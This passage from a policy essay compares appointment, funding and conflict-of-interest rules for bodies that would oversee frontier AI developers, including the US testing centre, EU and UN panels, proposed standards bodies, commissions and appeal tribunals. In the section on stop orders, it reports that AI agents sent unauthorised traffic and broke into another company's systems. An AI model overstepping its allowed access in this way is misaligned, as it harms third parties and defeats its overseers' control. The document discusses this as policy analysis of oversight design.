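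Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so no statute sets qualifications for its director, excludes candidates with industry ties or guarantees a term. The federal conflict-of-interest law applies, but it doesn't cover past employers, so Burns's history at Anthropic did not legally bar him from the job. He also had no fixed term to protect him when the administration later decided that this history disqualified him.

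This kind of unwritten test does more harm in a small field. Anthropic employs many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Its former staff, and current staff who might have considered public service, now have reason to think that the government doesn't want them. The centre's funding of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, also limits the pool.

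A draft bill from June 2026 would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The money would pay for many more testers, but the bill would protect the centre's director only if Congress added a fixed term or limits on dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, courts might strike down limits on dismissal if the centre gained real regulatory powers.

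### Investors as advisers

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from early 2025 until he stepped down in 2026, had financial ties to the industry while in the role. He is a venture capitalist, and the Associated Press notes that his expertise was in technology investment rather than the technical evaluation of models.

Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments when he took the post. The White House then gave him two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, which let him work on policies that could affect the interests he kept. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments he still held, directly or through his firm, including at least 449 in companies with links to AI. Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the rules.

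The number of investments is a poor guide to their value, and such waivers are meant for interests too small to matter. His public positions also haven't favoured the largest developers. In July 2026 he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competitors. But this doesn't show that his investments had no effect, because an investor in hundreds of smaller technology companies may gain if the two biggest developers lose influence.

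The administration thus treated Burns's past job at one developer as disqualifying but granted a more senior adviser a waiver for current investments. Evidence from drug committees and SEC lawyers supports more concern about current financial ties than about past jobs, since current ties were associated with biased votes and earlier private-sector work made no measurable difference.

Sacks remains influential. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Trump has since asked the council for a report on the risks of AI.

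In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. Under the terms it announced, he accepted limits on new investments and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which many products run) or safety tools for them. On that wording, he could keep shares in companies that only used such models. The government could still draw on what he had learned as an investor, while he gave up the stakes his work was most likely to affect.

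In October 2026 Trump put four existing officials in charge of coordinating AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the "Super Intelligence Force", and the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology chief. Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that the force has no statutory authority. It therefore has no statutory appointment criteria either. The Senate has confirmed all four for their regular posts, but it examined them as intelligence, competition, personnel and defence officials.

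### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for changes. The panel itself can't order a developer to do anything.

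The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the membership rules:

- Members need up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise in AI, its effects or another subject that helps to enforce the Act.
- During their term, they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.
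- The panel has at most 60 members. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area should have between one and three, if suitable candidates apply, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries.
- The Commission appoints the members after a public call for applications. If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

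The call was more specific about expertise, listing fields such as model evaluation, risk assessment and technical safeguards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The exclusion rule is narrow. An engineer who left a developer last week could join the panel, and could keep her shares in the company if she declared them, unless the Commission decided that they compromised her impartiality. The EU is stricter about the experts who assess medicines than about those who assess the most capable AI models, since the European Medicines Agency would turn away a scientist with shares in a drug company.

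The rule also concerns only the expert's own job and contracts. It doesn't clearly cover someone who works for an evaluation organisation that has a contract with a developer, and such organisations employ some of the best-qualified people. For these cases the panel relies on disclosure and on the Commission, which must consider possible conflicts before it gives a member a task. Members declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including the interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations with the members' CVs.

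Under the nationality rule, one member from each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area would fill half of the panel's 60 seats. The Commission can relax the rule if following it would leave gaps in expertise.

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission announced that it had filled all 60 seats. It says that most members work in academia, and its list includes people from every EU country, Norway and Iceland. Seven countries have the maximum of three members. Eleven members come from outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the rules allow, which suggests that the Commission found much of the expertise it wanted abroad.

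*Frontier AI Auditing* lists seven of the 60 people as authors, including Brundage. Some of those who would advise the EU on auditing methods have therefore also proposed how auditing should work. This is not improper, but a larger field would have more people to disagree with them.

The panel is better protected from developers than from the Commission. Members promise to act in the public interest and may not take instructions from anyone. But the Commission chooses them, assigns their tasks and decides every two years whether to renew their terms. A member who hopes for another term has some reason not to embarrass the AI Office. A single long term, like those at Italy's utility regulators, would remove that incentive, but it is less attractive in a field where expertise goes out of date quickly.

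A qualified alert needs a majority of the panel's members, so at least 31 must support it if every seat is full. If many members had to withdraw because of ties to a large developer, the rest might struggle to reach a majority unless the panel's rules of procedure excluded those who withdrew from the count. The ban on current jobs and contracts makes this less likely, but shares and research funding could still cause withdrawals.

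### The UN panel and California's vetoed board

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who summarise research for governments and have no regulatory powers. The secretary-general nominates candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

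The UN's rules for the 40-member panel require relevant expertise, balance between regions and between men and women, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. They exclude UN employees but not people who work for AI companies. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so one developer could have at most two of its staff on the panel. The limit covers current affiliations, so a developer's former employees and shareholders would not count towards it.

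That rule is probably strict enough for a panel that writes reports. A member who works for an AI developer can correct a factual error about how companies train models, and the other 38 or 39 members can outvote her. The rule would be much too loose for a body that decided whether her employer could release a product.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models that would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have approved regulations on audits and on which models the law covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

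The governor would have appointed five of the board's members with the state senate's consent. The bill reserved one seat each for the open-source community and the AI industry, and one each for experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Leaders of the two houses of the legislature would have chosen the other four members, for whom the bill required no particular expertise.

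Members could not have held a financial interest in any company the board regulated, either when appointed or during their term. The member from the AI industry would therefore have had to come from a company outside the law's scope or give up every stake in a company it covered. That member could have come from a start-up that built products on other companies' models. But someone from such a start-up might have known little about how the largest developers trained their models, and the start-up would have depended on one of those developers as a supplier.

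The SB 1047 board also illustrates the danger Warrick Smith saw in giving each specialist a separate field. It would have had one guaranteed expert in AI safety and one in weapons, so on a question about biological weapons the other eight members might have followed a single colleague. Splitting the appointments between the governor and the legislature would have made it harder for one politician to control the board, but it would not have helped the other members check that expert's judgment.

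### An industry-funded body or a federal agency

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States.

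TechCentral reports that independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. AI developers would provide most of the money. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding to attract the best technical people and pay for large-scale testing. He has a point, since the US testing centre, with $10 million a year, can't match the salaries that developers pay.

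The majority's independence would depend on how the body defines "independent", and TechCentral lists the board's make-up among the unresolved questions. FINRA treats people as public members after as little as a year away from the industry. If an AI body copied that definition without a rule on share ownership, a former executive with most of her wealth in one developer could take an independent seat. The proposal also doesn't say who would choose the independent members. If developers helped choose them, they might have a lot of influence over the board without holding a majority of seats.

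The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported Hassabis's proposal. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them and who could take part.

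Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the companies he criticised, but his complaint shows that "industry" isn't a single interest. A rule that OpenAI could meet easily might ruin a smaller competitor. If the board reserved only a few seats for industry and the largest developers took them, smaller firms would have reason to demand seats too, and the board would grow as Smith predicted.

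Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objected that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while "giving governments cover to appear to be doing something". He also observed that comparable international standards bodies had worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

Later in September, several developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes internal and external reviews of their work. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms, but a developer largely chooses which firm reviews it, and can limit what the firm sees or stop using it.

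In a June essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, and compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An AI agency could borrow criteria from the FAA, whose head must by law have experience in a field directly related to aviation and may not own shares in an aviation company.

Both rules would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation. Airlines, the armed forces, airports and manufacturers train large numbers of people in aviation, so a president has plenty of choice even when experience is required. For an agency that oversees frontier developers, requiring "experience in a field directly related to AI" could admit almost anyone in technology, while requiring "experience in evaluating frontier models" might leave a few hundred people. AI companies are also harder to define than aviation companies. A ban on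 owning their shares would have to specify whether it covered every chipmaker, cloud provider and retailer that uses AI, or only the developers that the agency regulated.

### Private evaluators under government supervision

The draft bill that would write the US testing centre into law also has rules for outside audits. Developers would publish their plans for catastrophic risks, and "independent verification organizations" would audit them under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, also wrote the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has been revising that act, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

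Obernolte, a Republican, had not accepted Trahan's changes by the start of December, but she may proceed without him. Her party, the Democrats, won control of both houses of Congress in November. Trump could still veto a bill, and his administration would appoint the officials who carried it out.

Under any such law, appointment criteria would affect evaluators indirectly, because the government would approve organisations, which would then hire the evaluators. The developer might choose among the approved organisations. A rule against financial ties would have to cover all three steps, because a carefully vetted evaluator can still work for an organisation that gets most of its income from one developer.

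Anthropic's own draft bill addresses this partly through a rule on payment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing a Politico report, describes a system in which evaluators register with the Commerce Department and developers may pay them only if the payment does not affect their independence. The principle is sound but hard to apply, since an evaluator who depends on a client for repeat business may not notice the effect herself. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, and they want research into ways to stop developers paying evaluators directly.

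Evaluators would have considerable influence under Anthropic's bill. If one found a risk that a model was about to contribute to a catastrophe, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge, who could stop the release. If the evaluator reported nothing, the later steps might not happen.

The Commerce Department would also have considerable influence, since it would decide which evaluators could register. Its testing centre lost its leader within days, reportedly because the White House disliked his former employer. Without published registration criteria, the administration could exclude an evaluator because it disliked the evaluator's findings or was in a dispute with a company where the evaluator's staff had worked. Clear criteria and a right to appeal would make that harder.

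*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting oversight board. It would have the power to withdraw accreditation from weak auditors, and its standards would need final government approval. This could make the choice of evaluators somewhat more independent of ministers. How much more would depend on who appointed the new body's board, and the board's members would come from much the same pool as the auditors.

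California legislators have also considered private evaluators. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, after considering their independence from the industry and their staff's qualifications. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Both bills set criteria for the organisations or auditors doing the technical work, whereas SB 1047 had set them for a public board.

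### The rules compared

The table includes existing bodies, one that a governor vetoed and several proposed ones. A dash means that a proposal, as reported, does not specify the rule.

| | Expertise | Exclusion | Composition | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US testing centre** | None in law | General federal ethics rules only | None in law | The Commerce Department, reportedly with White House involvement |
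| **EU scientific panel** | Up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical knowledge | No job with a provider during the term, or contract that could affect independence. Other interests declared | At most 60, with limits by nationality and a preference for gender balance | The European Commission, after a public call |
| **UN scientific panel** | Relevant expertise | No UN employees. Conflicts declared | 40, with at most two from one country or affiliation, and regional and gender balance | The secretary-general proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
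| **SB 1047 board (vetoed)** | Three of nine seats for experts in stated fields | No financial interest in a regulated company | One industry seat and one open-source seat | The governor for five seats, with senate consent, and legislative leaders for four |
| **Hassabis's standards body** | Technical experts in the majority | — | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | — |
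| **Amodei's federal agency** | — | — | — | — |
| **June draft's verification organisations** | — | "Independent", with no further definition reported | — | Commerce oversees the organisations |
| **Evaluators in Anthropic's bill** | — | Payment must not affect independence | — | Commerce registers the evaluators |
| **Auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*** | Deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance | Lead auditor holds no direct shares in the audited company. Others disclose theirs | Specialists can combine in one team | An accreditation programme |

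Most of the gaps are in proposals that exist only as essays, drafts or press reports, and legislators may fill them later. The order of decisions still matters. Hassabis's outline specifies who should test the models, when, and who should fund the work, but leaves the definition of an independent member for later negotiation. The developers that fund the body will have a strong position in that negotiation.

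### Selling, waiting or capping the number

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025 and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, has suggested three ways an oversight body could deal with its members' industry ties. It could require members to sell their stakes, bar people who recently worked in the industry, or cap the proportion of members who come from it. Each option would exclude a different part of the pool of AI experts.

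Requiring appointees to sell their shares in AI developers would keep former employees eligible and address the tie that the evidence gives most reason to worry about. This would be hardest on early employees, whose shares in private developers can be difficult to sell. If a developer bought back an appointee's shares, someone outside the company should set the price, because an unusually high one would amount to a gift to a future regulator.

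A bar on recent employees would be simple to check, since employment dates are easier to establish than the value of private shares. But it would exclude the people with the most current knowledge, and it would not address shares kept from a job that ended five years ago. Many of the developers' safety and testing teams are only a few years old, so a five-year bar like the one for an accountant who chairs the auditors' regulator could exclude nearly everyone who had ever worked in them.

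A cap on members with ties to AI developers would let the body use some people with recent experience while others held the majority. Legislators would have to decide which ties counted. If only current employees of developers counted, the cap would miss shareholders, consultants and academics with large corporate grants. If every grant or computing credit counted, there might be too few people left to fill the majority of seats.

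The EU panel offers some evidence on whether a majority without current industry jobs is possible. The European Commission found 60 people who could meet its ban on employment and contracts with providers. But they serve part-time and may keep shares, so it is unclear how many would give up their investments for a full-time post. The panel also covers much more than testing, including law and fundamental rights. Because its rules favour Europeans, it is an even weaker guide to the pool for an American commission. If Congress required members to be US citizens, as it does for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, only two people on the EU panel's published list would apparently qualify.

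## Would a commission, a tribunal or a mixture suit a body overseeing frontier AI developers?

A body overseeing frontier AI developers would have four functions: writing standards, testing models before release, ordering a developer to stop, and hearing appeals. These functions need different knowledge, run at different speeds and affect different numbers of firms, so an appointment rule that suits one can fail for another. A tribunal suits appeals, but a standing commission suits the other three functions better. That makes a mixture attractive, although the two bodies would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

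### What each function demands

Standards set out what a developer must test for and what counts as a pass. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a technical deficit, in which legislators and officials struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements. It also describes a democratic deficit, in which industry groups write the requirements instead, so private parties decide how much risk the public should bear. The people who write standards therefore need judgment about public risk as well as technical knowledge.

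A standard can take months to write. It applies to every developer, so a member with a tie to any of them has a stake in it. If all such members withdrew, a commission could rarely form a quorum, as the earlier calculation showed. Members who write standards therefore need to end their ties before they join.

They will also have to revise the standards often. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warn that the science of testing these models is unsettled and that models change between tests. They propose certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a single result. But frequent revision carries a risk of influence by developers, who are usually the most technically capable parties in this field. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier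 AI*, a commentary on a framework that OpenAI proposed in June, points out that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it.

Testing needs the scarcest skills and has a deadline. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release. According to Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), METR had a month this spring with unreleased models at four developers. Each test concerns one developer's model. Staff do most of the work, and board members mainly need to know enough to question the results.

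A deadline favours the developer if the tester is short of staff. OpenAI's framework would require a government test before release, but Khan explains that the tester could not block the release and that the developer could go ahead if the test overran. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated very roughly that a public body in the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. Paying 200 people $50,000 each would use up the American testing centre's $10 million a year, leaving nothing for computing power.

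A regulator may have to issue a stop order within hours. In November 2026 a panel of experts advised California to let state officials shut down a dangerous AI system if its developer refuses to contain it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Such an order usually affects one firm. Whoever issues it has to understand a test result or an incident report, and weigh the danger of waiting against the harm a mistaken order would do. An experienced safety regulator from another industry may make that judgment better than a brilliant researcher.

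Understanding an incident can take much longer than deciding what to do about it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. By then agents had broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. A regulator may also understand a problem and still hold back. Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that a supervisor record its decisions not to act, as well as its stop orders.

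An appeal normally involves one developer, and the people who hear it should have had no part in the original decision. They need legal skill and enough technical knowledge to follow the evidence. A developer that challenges an emergency stop needs an answer within days, while a dispute over a fine can take months. There would also be smaller disputes. OpenAI's framework would let developers remove trade secrets and security details from their published safety reports, and Khan notes that someone would have to rule on contested removals.

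### A commission

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues that Congress should create a commission to regulate AI, probably with five members. He thinks several members would deliberate more than a single head and bring more perspectives to the top of the agency. He would let the commission make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

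A commission also has the advantage of continuity. Commissioners who have followed a developer through several releases know which of its assurances proved true. If their own tests reveal a gap in a standard, they can change the standard. They can also open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, which matters when a developer does not want to report a problem.

The main objection to a commission is that it would oversee so few firms. Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, so commissioners with ties to them would often have to withdraw. A commission can avoid this only by appointing people who have given up their ties, which shrinks the pool of candidates at the start.

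After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss the members of an American commission at will. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to respect their protection from dismissal, though he accepts that nobody could enforce the promise. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, treats the ruling as a reason to prefer independent standards and auditors to a federal agency. But a private board can't order an unwilling developer to stop unless a law or contract gives it that power, so someone in government would probably have to hold the power instead.

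### A tribunal

A tribunal can exclude anyone with a tie to the developer in a particular case, so its list of members could include people who would never give up their careers for full-time office. This is probably the best arrangement for a single dispute about a single model.

A tribunal acts only when someone brings a case. A developer will appeal if a regulator blocks a safe model, but the people a dangerous model might harm may never hear that the regulator approved it. Appeals would therefore correct overly strict decisions far more often than overly lenient ones. The law could let a state attorney general or a public-interest group challenge a release, but it would need to prevent competitors from using such challenges to delay one another.

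*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, and found that public inspections often start from a complaint or a sign of risk because agencies lack the capacity to inspect everyone. An agency overseeing five frontier developers could inspect them all, so it has less excuse to wait for complaints.

A small industry also produces few cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each release four major models a year and one release in ten leads to a dispute. Panels of three would then hear two cases a year, filling six places. Someone on a list of 30 would sit once every five years, which is too rarely to learn the job. A list of 12 would give each member a case every two years but leave fewer people to replace those with conflicts of interest. Attaching the panel to an existing court would ease the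 problem, because its members would also hear other technical cases.

Case-by-case checks for conflicts of interest also work less well when the firms compete closely. A stop order against one developer helps the others, so a member with shares in any of the five has an interest in almost every case. The tribunal would have to ban such shares, and could be flexible mainly about past jobs and research links.

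### An industry-funded body under government supervision

Developers can pay the salaries that attract skilled testers, and they own the computing power that large tests require. Nguyen and his co-authors think the choice of institutional form was never the hard part, and that a body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, could be a reasonable answer if it reported to a federal agency.

The main difficulty is that such a body depends on the firms it judges. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose securities they rated and lost much of the public's trust during the 2008 financial crisis. They also describe a worry about "composition drift", in which a board keeps its public majority but the public members acquire new interests that diverge from the public's. A check at appointment can't catch this, so members would have to declare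 their interests again every year and lose their public status if those interests changed.

Government supervision is not guaranteed either. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body would reportedly certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain unknown. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that the voluntary accord several developers signed with Trump names no agency to supervise compliance, does not identify the auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test.

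Nguyen and colleagues would reduce the dependence by dividing the money according to its use. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for standards. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Each agreement would last several years and cover both funding and access to models, including those a developer uses only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral money would come from. Congress is the obvious source, but a later Congress could cut the funding.

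Accounting provides a precedent for separating a body's members from its funders. According to Gadinis, the international accounting standards board was a club of the profession until the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules. In 2001 the board broke away from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, gave up their links to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments. Sunstein hesitantly raises the further possibility of requiring AI companies by law to fund their regulator. A developer could then not threaten to withdraw its funding.

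Hadfield and Clark propose a market instead of a single body. Governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and each developer would have to buy the services of one. Competition would give the private regulators a reason to invent better tests, which Hadfield and Clark doubt the public sector would do. (Clark works at Anthropic.) With only five customers, however, a private regulator that lost one might lose a fifth of its market, and it could easily keep that customer by being lenient. The government could revoke the regulator's licence, but only if it employed people who could recognise a lenient test.

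The California panel suggested that the state consider having officials, instead of developers, assign evaluations to licensed auditors. That would remove most of the auditors' incentive to please developers, but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on.

### A mixture

In a mixture, a standing body would set standards, run tests and issue stop orders, and a separate panel would hear appeals. Public and private staff could share the testing. Stein and colleagues studied nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm was severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify and a few firms dominated the market. All these conditions apply to frontier AI.

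They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could check a developer's management and security under public oversight. The nine cases offer a pattern to consider, but they show only who audits each industry and do not measure how well the auditing works.

An American version might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

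- Five full-time commissioners write the standards and decide on stop orders. Public money pays for this work.
- Career staff run the most sensitive tests and assign licensed evaluators to the others. A compulsory levy on developers pays for the testing, and the law guarantees access to models.
- One commissioner is always on duty and can halt a release or a training run for 72 hours. Only the full commission can extend the halt.
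- A committee led by judges selects 15 part-time members for an appeal list. They sit in panels of three and rule on a stop order within ten days.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for stop orders, with a short emergency stop, which only an independent body can extend, and a fast right of appeal. The supervisor they propose could halt a training run above a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

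The main objection to a mixture is the number of people it needs. In the first section's invented example, only 20 experts had no ties, and five commissioners and 15 appeal members would take all of them. The design becomes feasible if some seats go to non-specialists. The two bodies would need only eight technical experts if the requirement covered three commissioners and five appeal members. Some of those five could have ties to one developer, because they could still hear cases about the others.

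The need for secrecy would further shrink the pool of eligible experts. Nguyen and colleagues expect the tests to produce findings that are national security secrets and to make the testing body a prime target for spies. They propose that a small group with security clearances pass on intelligence to improve the tests. But they also want seats for allied governments, whose representatives might not be allowed to see the most sensitive results. Some members of the appeal panel would also need clearances to review the evidence behind certain stop orders.

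In the United States, members of a separate appeal panel might have the protection from dismissal that commissioners have lost. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can give that protection to the judges of specialist courts inside the government.

### Three candidates under one set of rules

Three hypothetical candidates show how much the body's design matters. A safety researcher left a developer eight months ago and still holds shares in it. A professor owns no shares, but her laboratory relies on computing credits from a developer. A former minister left office three years ago and has no technical training.

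Suppose the same rules apply to every design:

1. Nobody may vote while holding shares in a frontier developer.
2. Board members must have left any job at a developer at least a year ago. Tribunal members can join sooner, but can't hear a former employer's cases until three years after they left.
3. Computing credits count as research funding at their market price. Anyone who gets more than a quarter of their research funding from one developer has a tie to it. Board members must end the tie, while tribunal members stay out of that developer's cases.
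4. Most members of a board must have experience of testing or investigating complex technical systems. The others need experience in law, public administration or safety regulation. Every tribunal panel has one technical member and two lawyers.
5. Nobody may join within two years of holding ministerial or party office.
6. An industry-funded board may reserve a minority of its seats for people with industry ties. The first three rules do not apply to those seats.

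| | Commission | Tribunal | Industry-funded board | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety researcher** | In four months, if she sells her shares | Now, if she sells her shares, but not for her former employer's cases | Industry seat now, with her shares. Independent seat in four months, if she sells them | Appeal list now or commission in four months, if she sells her shares |
| **Professor** | Only if she replaces enough of the credits | Now, but not for that developer's cases | Industry seat now. Independent seat only if she replaces enough of the credits | Appeal list now, but not for that developer's cases. Commission if she replaces enough of the credits |
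| **Former minister** | A non-technical seat now | Only if he is a lawyer | An independent, non-technical seat now | A non-technical commission seat now. Appeal list only if he is a lawyer |

The researcher's chances of appointment depend more on her shares than on her recent job. The job only means a four-month wait, but if the developer is private and won't let her sell her shares, she can take only the industry seat. If she doesn't get that seat, she could still give evidence without a vote.

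The professor faces the hardest choice because she might have to close her laboratory to become a commissioner. A legislature could help her by providing public computing power. The California panel recommended funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Such a service could make many academics eligible without relaxing any rule.

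The former minister gets onto a board most easily, although he knows the least about AI. He may know how to defend a budget or run an inquiry. But the fifth rule's only test of his independence is two years out of office, which will not end his loyalty to his party, so who selects him matters more than it does for the others.

The industry-funded board also has a loophole. Suppose it has nine seats, four of them for industry, and five members must be technical experts. If experts fill all four industry seats, only one of the five independent members has to be an expert. The other four could be people like the former minister, and the independent members would then outnumber the industry's experts without being able to challenge them. The fourth rule should require a technical majority among the independent members as well.

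Rosenbacke and colleagues have published a term sheet for a much less powerful body. It would judge whether each developer has properly explained who can halt its work, and publish the results. The body would have five to seven members, with one each from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI. They would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No developer or fund being judged would get a seat or supply more than 20% of the money. That limit would require at least five developers if only developers paid, but the levy also covers large investors.

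The term sheet does not mention members' own shares, computing credits or party office. The researcher could therefore take the safety seat and keep her shares, and the professor could take it and keep her credits. This omission would do limited harm on a body that only publishes opinions, but a legislature should not copy it for one that can block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

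### Experts who share the developers' outlook

None of these rules would exclude an expert who has no financial tie to developers but sees the field much as they do. Testers and developers often train in the same departments and read the same research. They may therefore agree about which dangers to test for and overlook others. The grant reviewers Li studied, without any company paying them to do so, favoured applicants whose work was close to their own.

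Raji and colleagues give an example of what independent testers can miss. The National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software but for years did not measure accuracy by demographic group, so it missed an error rate for Asian and African American faces up to 100 times the rate for white men. Outside researchers had drawn attention to the issue with an audit called *Gender Shades*. The institute had no software to sell, so a stricter rule on financial ties would not have helped.

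A rule excluding candidates with the wrong outlook would be dangerous, because the selector would have to judge their opinions and a government could use the rule to exclude its critics. A rule that treated everyone from the industry as sympathetic to it would also exclude some of its best-informed critics. Jacob Coxon, for example, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives".

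A mixture of professions would be better. Someone from public health might ask who would be harmed first and how anyone would notice, while a specialist in model testing might not. For the evaluations, Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a research institution with expertise in national security, such as RAND, with a non-profit with expertise in civil and political rights, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Warrick Smith warned that a single outsider on a board may defer to the specialists, so it would be wise to appoint at least two.

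Auditors who appear to agree with developers may sometimes just be cautious. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, who might otherwise stop working with them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a rule about payment would not remove this pressure. Guaranteeing auditors access to models would remove it, especially if officials decided who tested each model.

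### Ties to advocacy groups and their funders

Developers could fairly complain if the rules barred their consultants from voting but not employees of groups that campaign to halt frontier AI. The studies of drug advisers, patent examiners and SEC lawyers measured ties to companies and law firms, so they provide no evidence on whether ties to advocacy groups affect votes in the same way.

An advocacy group usually makes no profit from a particular decision, and it states its aims openly. But a campaigner's job and reputation may depend on the outcome as much as a consultant's do, and someone who relies on one foundation for her income has reason to please it. The foundation may also own shares in a developer, which would make the tie financial as well. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest organisations but do not say which ties should disqualify the people who fill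 them.

The sample rules could treat advocacy ties much as they treat ties to developers. A board member would have to give up any paid job with a group that lobbies or sues over frontier AI. Receiving more than a quarter of one's research funding from a single foundation would count as a tie. Recusal would be of little use, because a campaign against frontier AI concerns every developer and the member would have to withdraw from nearly every decision. Limiting how many members depend on the same funder would work better. This limit would matter most if a few foundations paid for much of the independent research.

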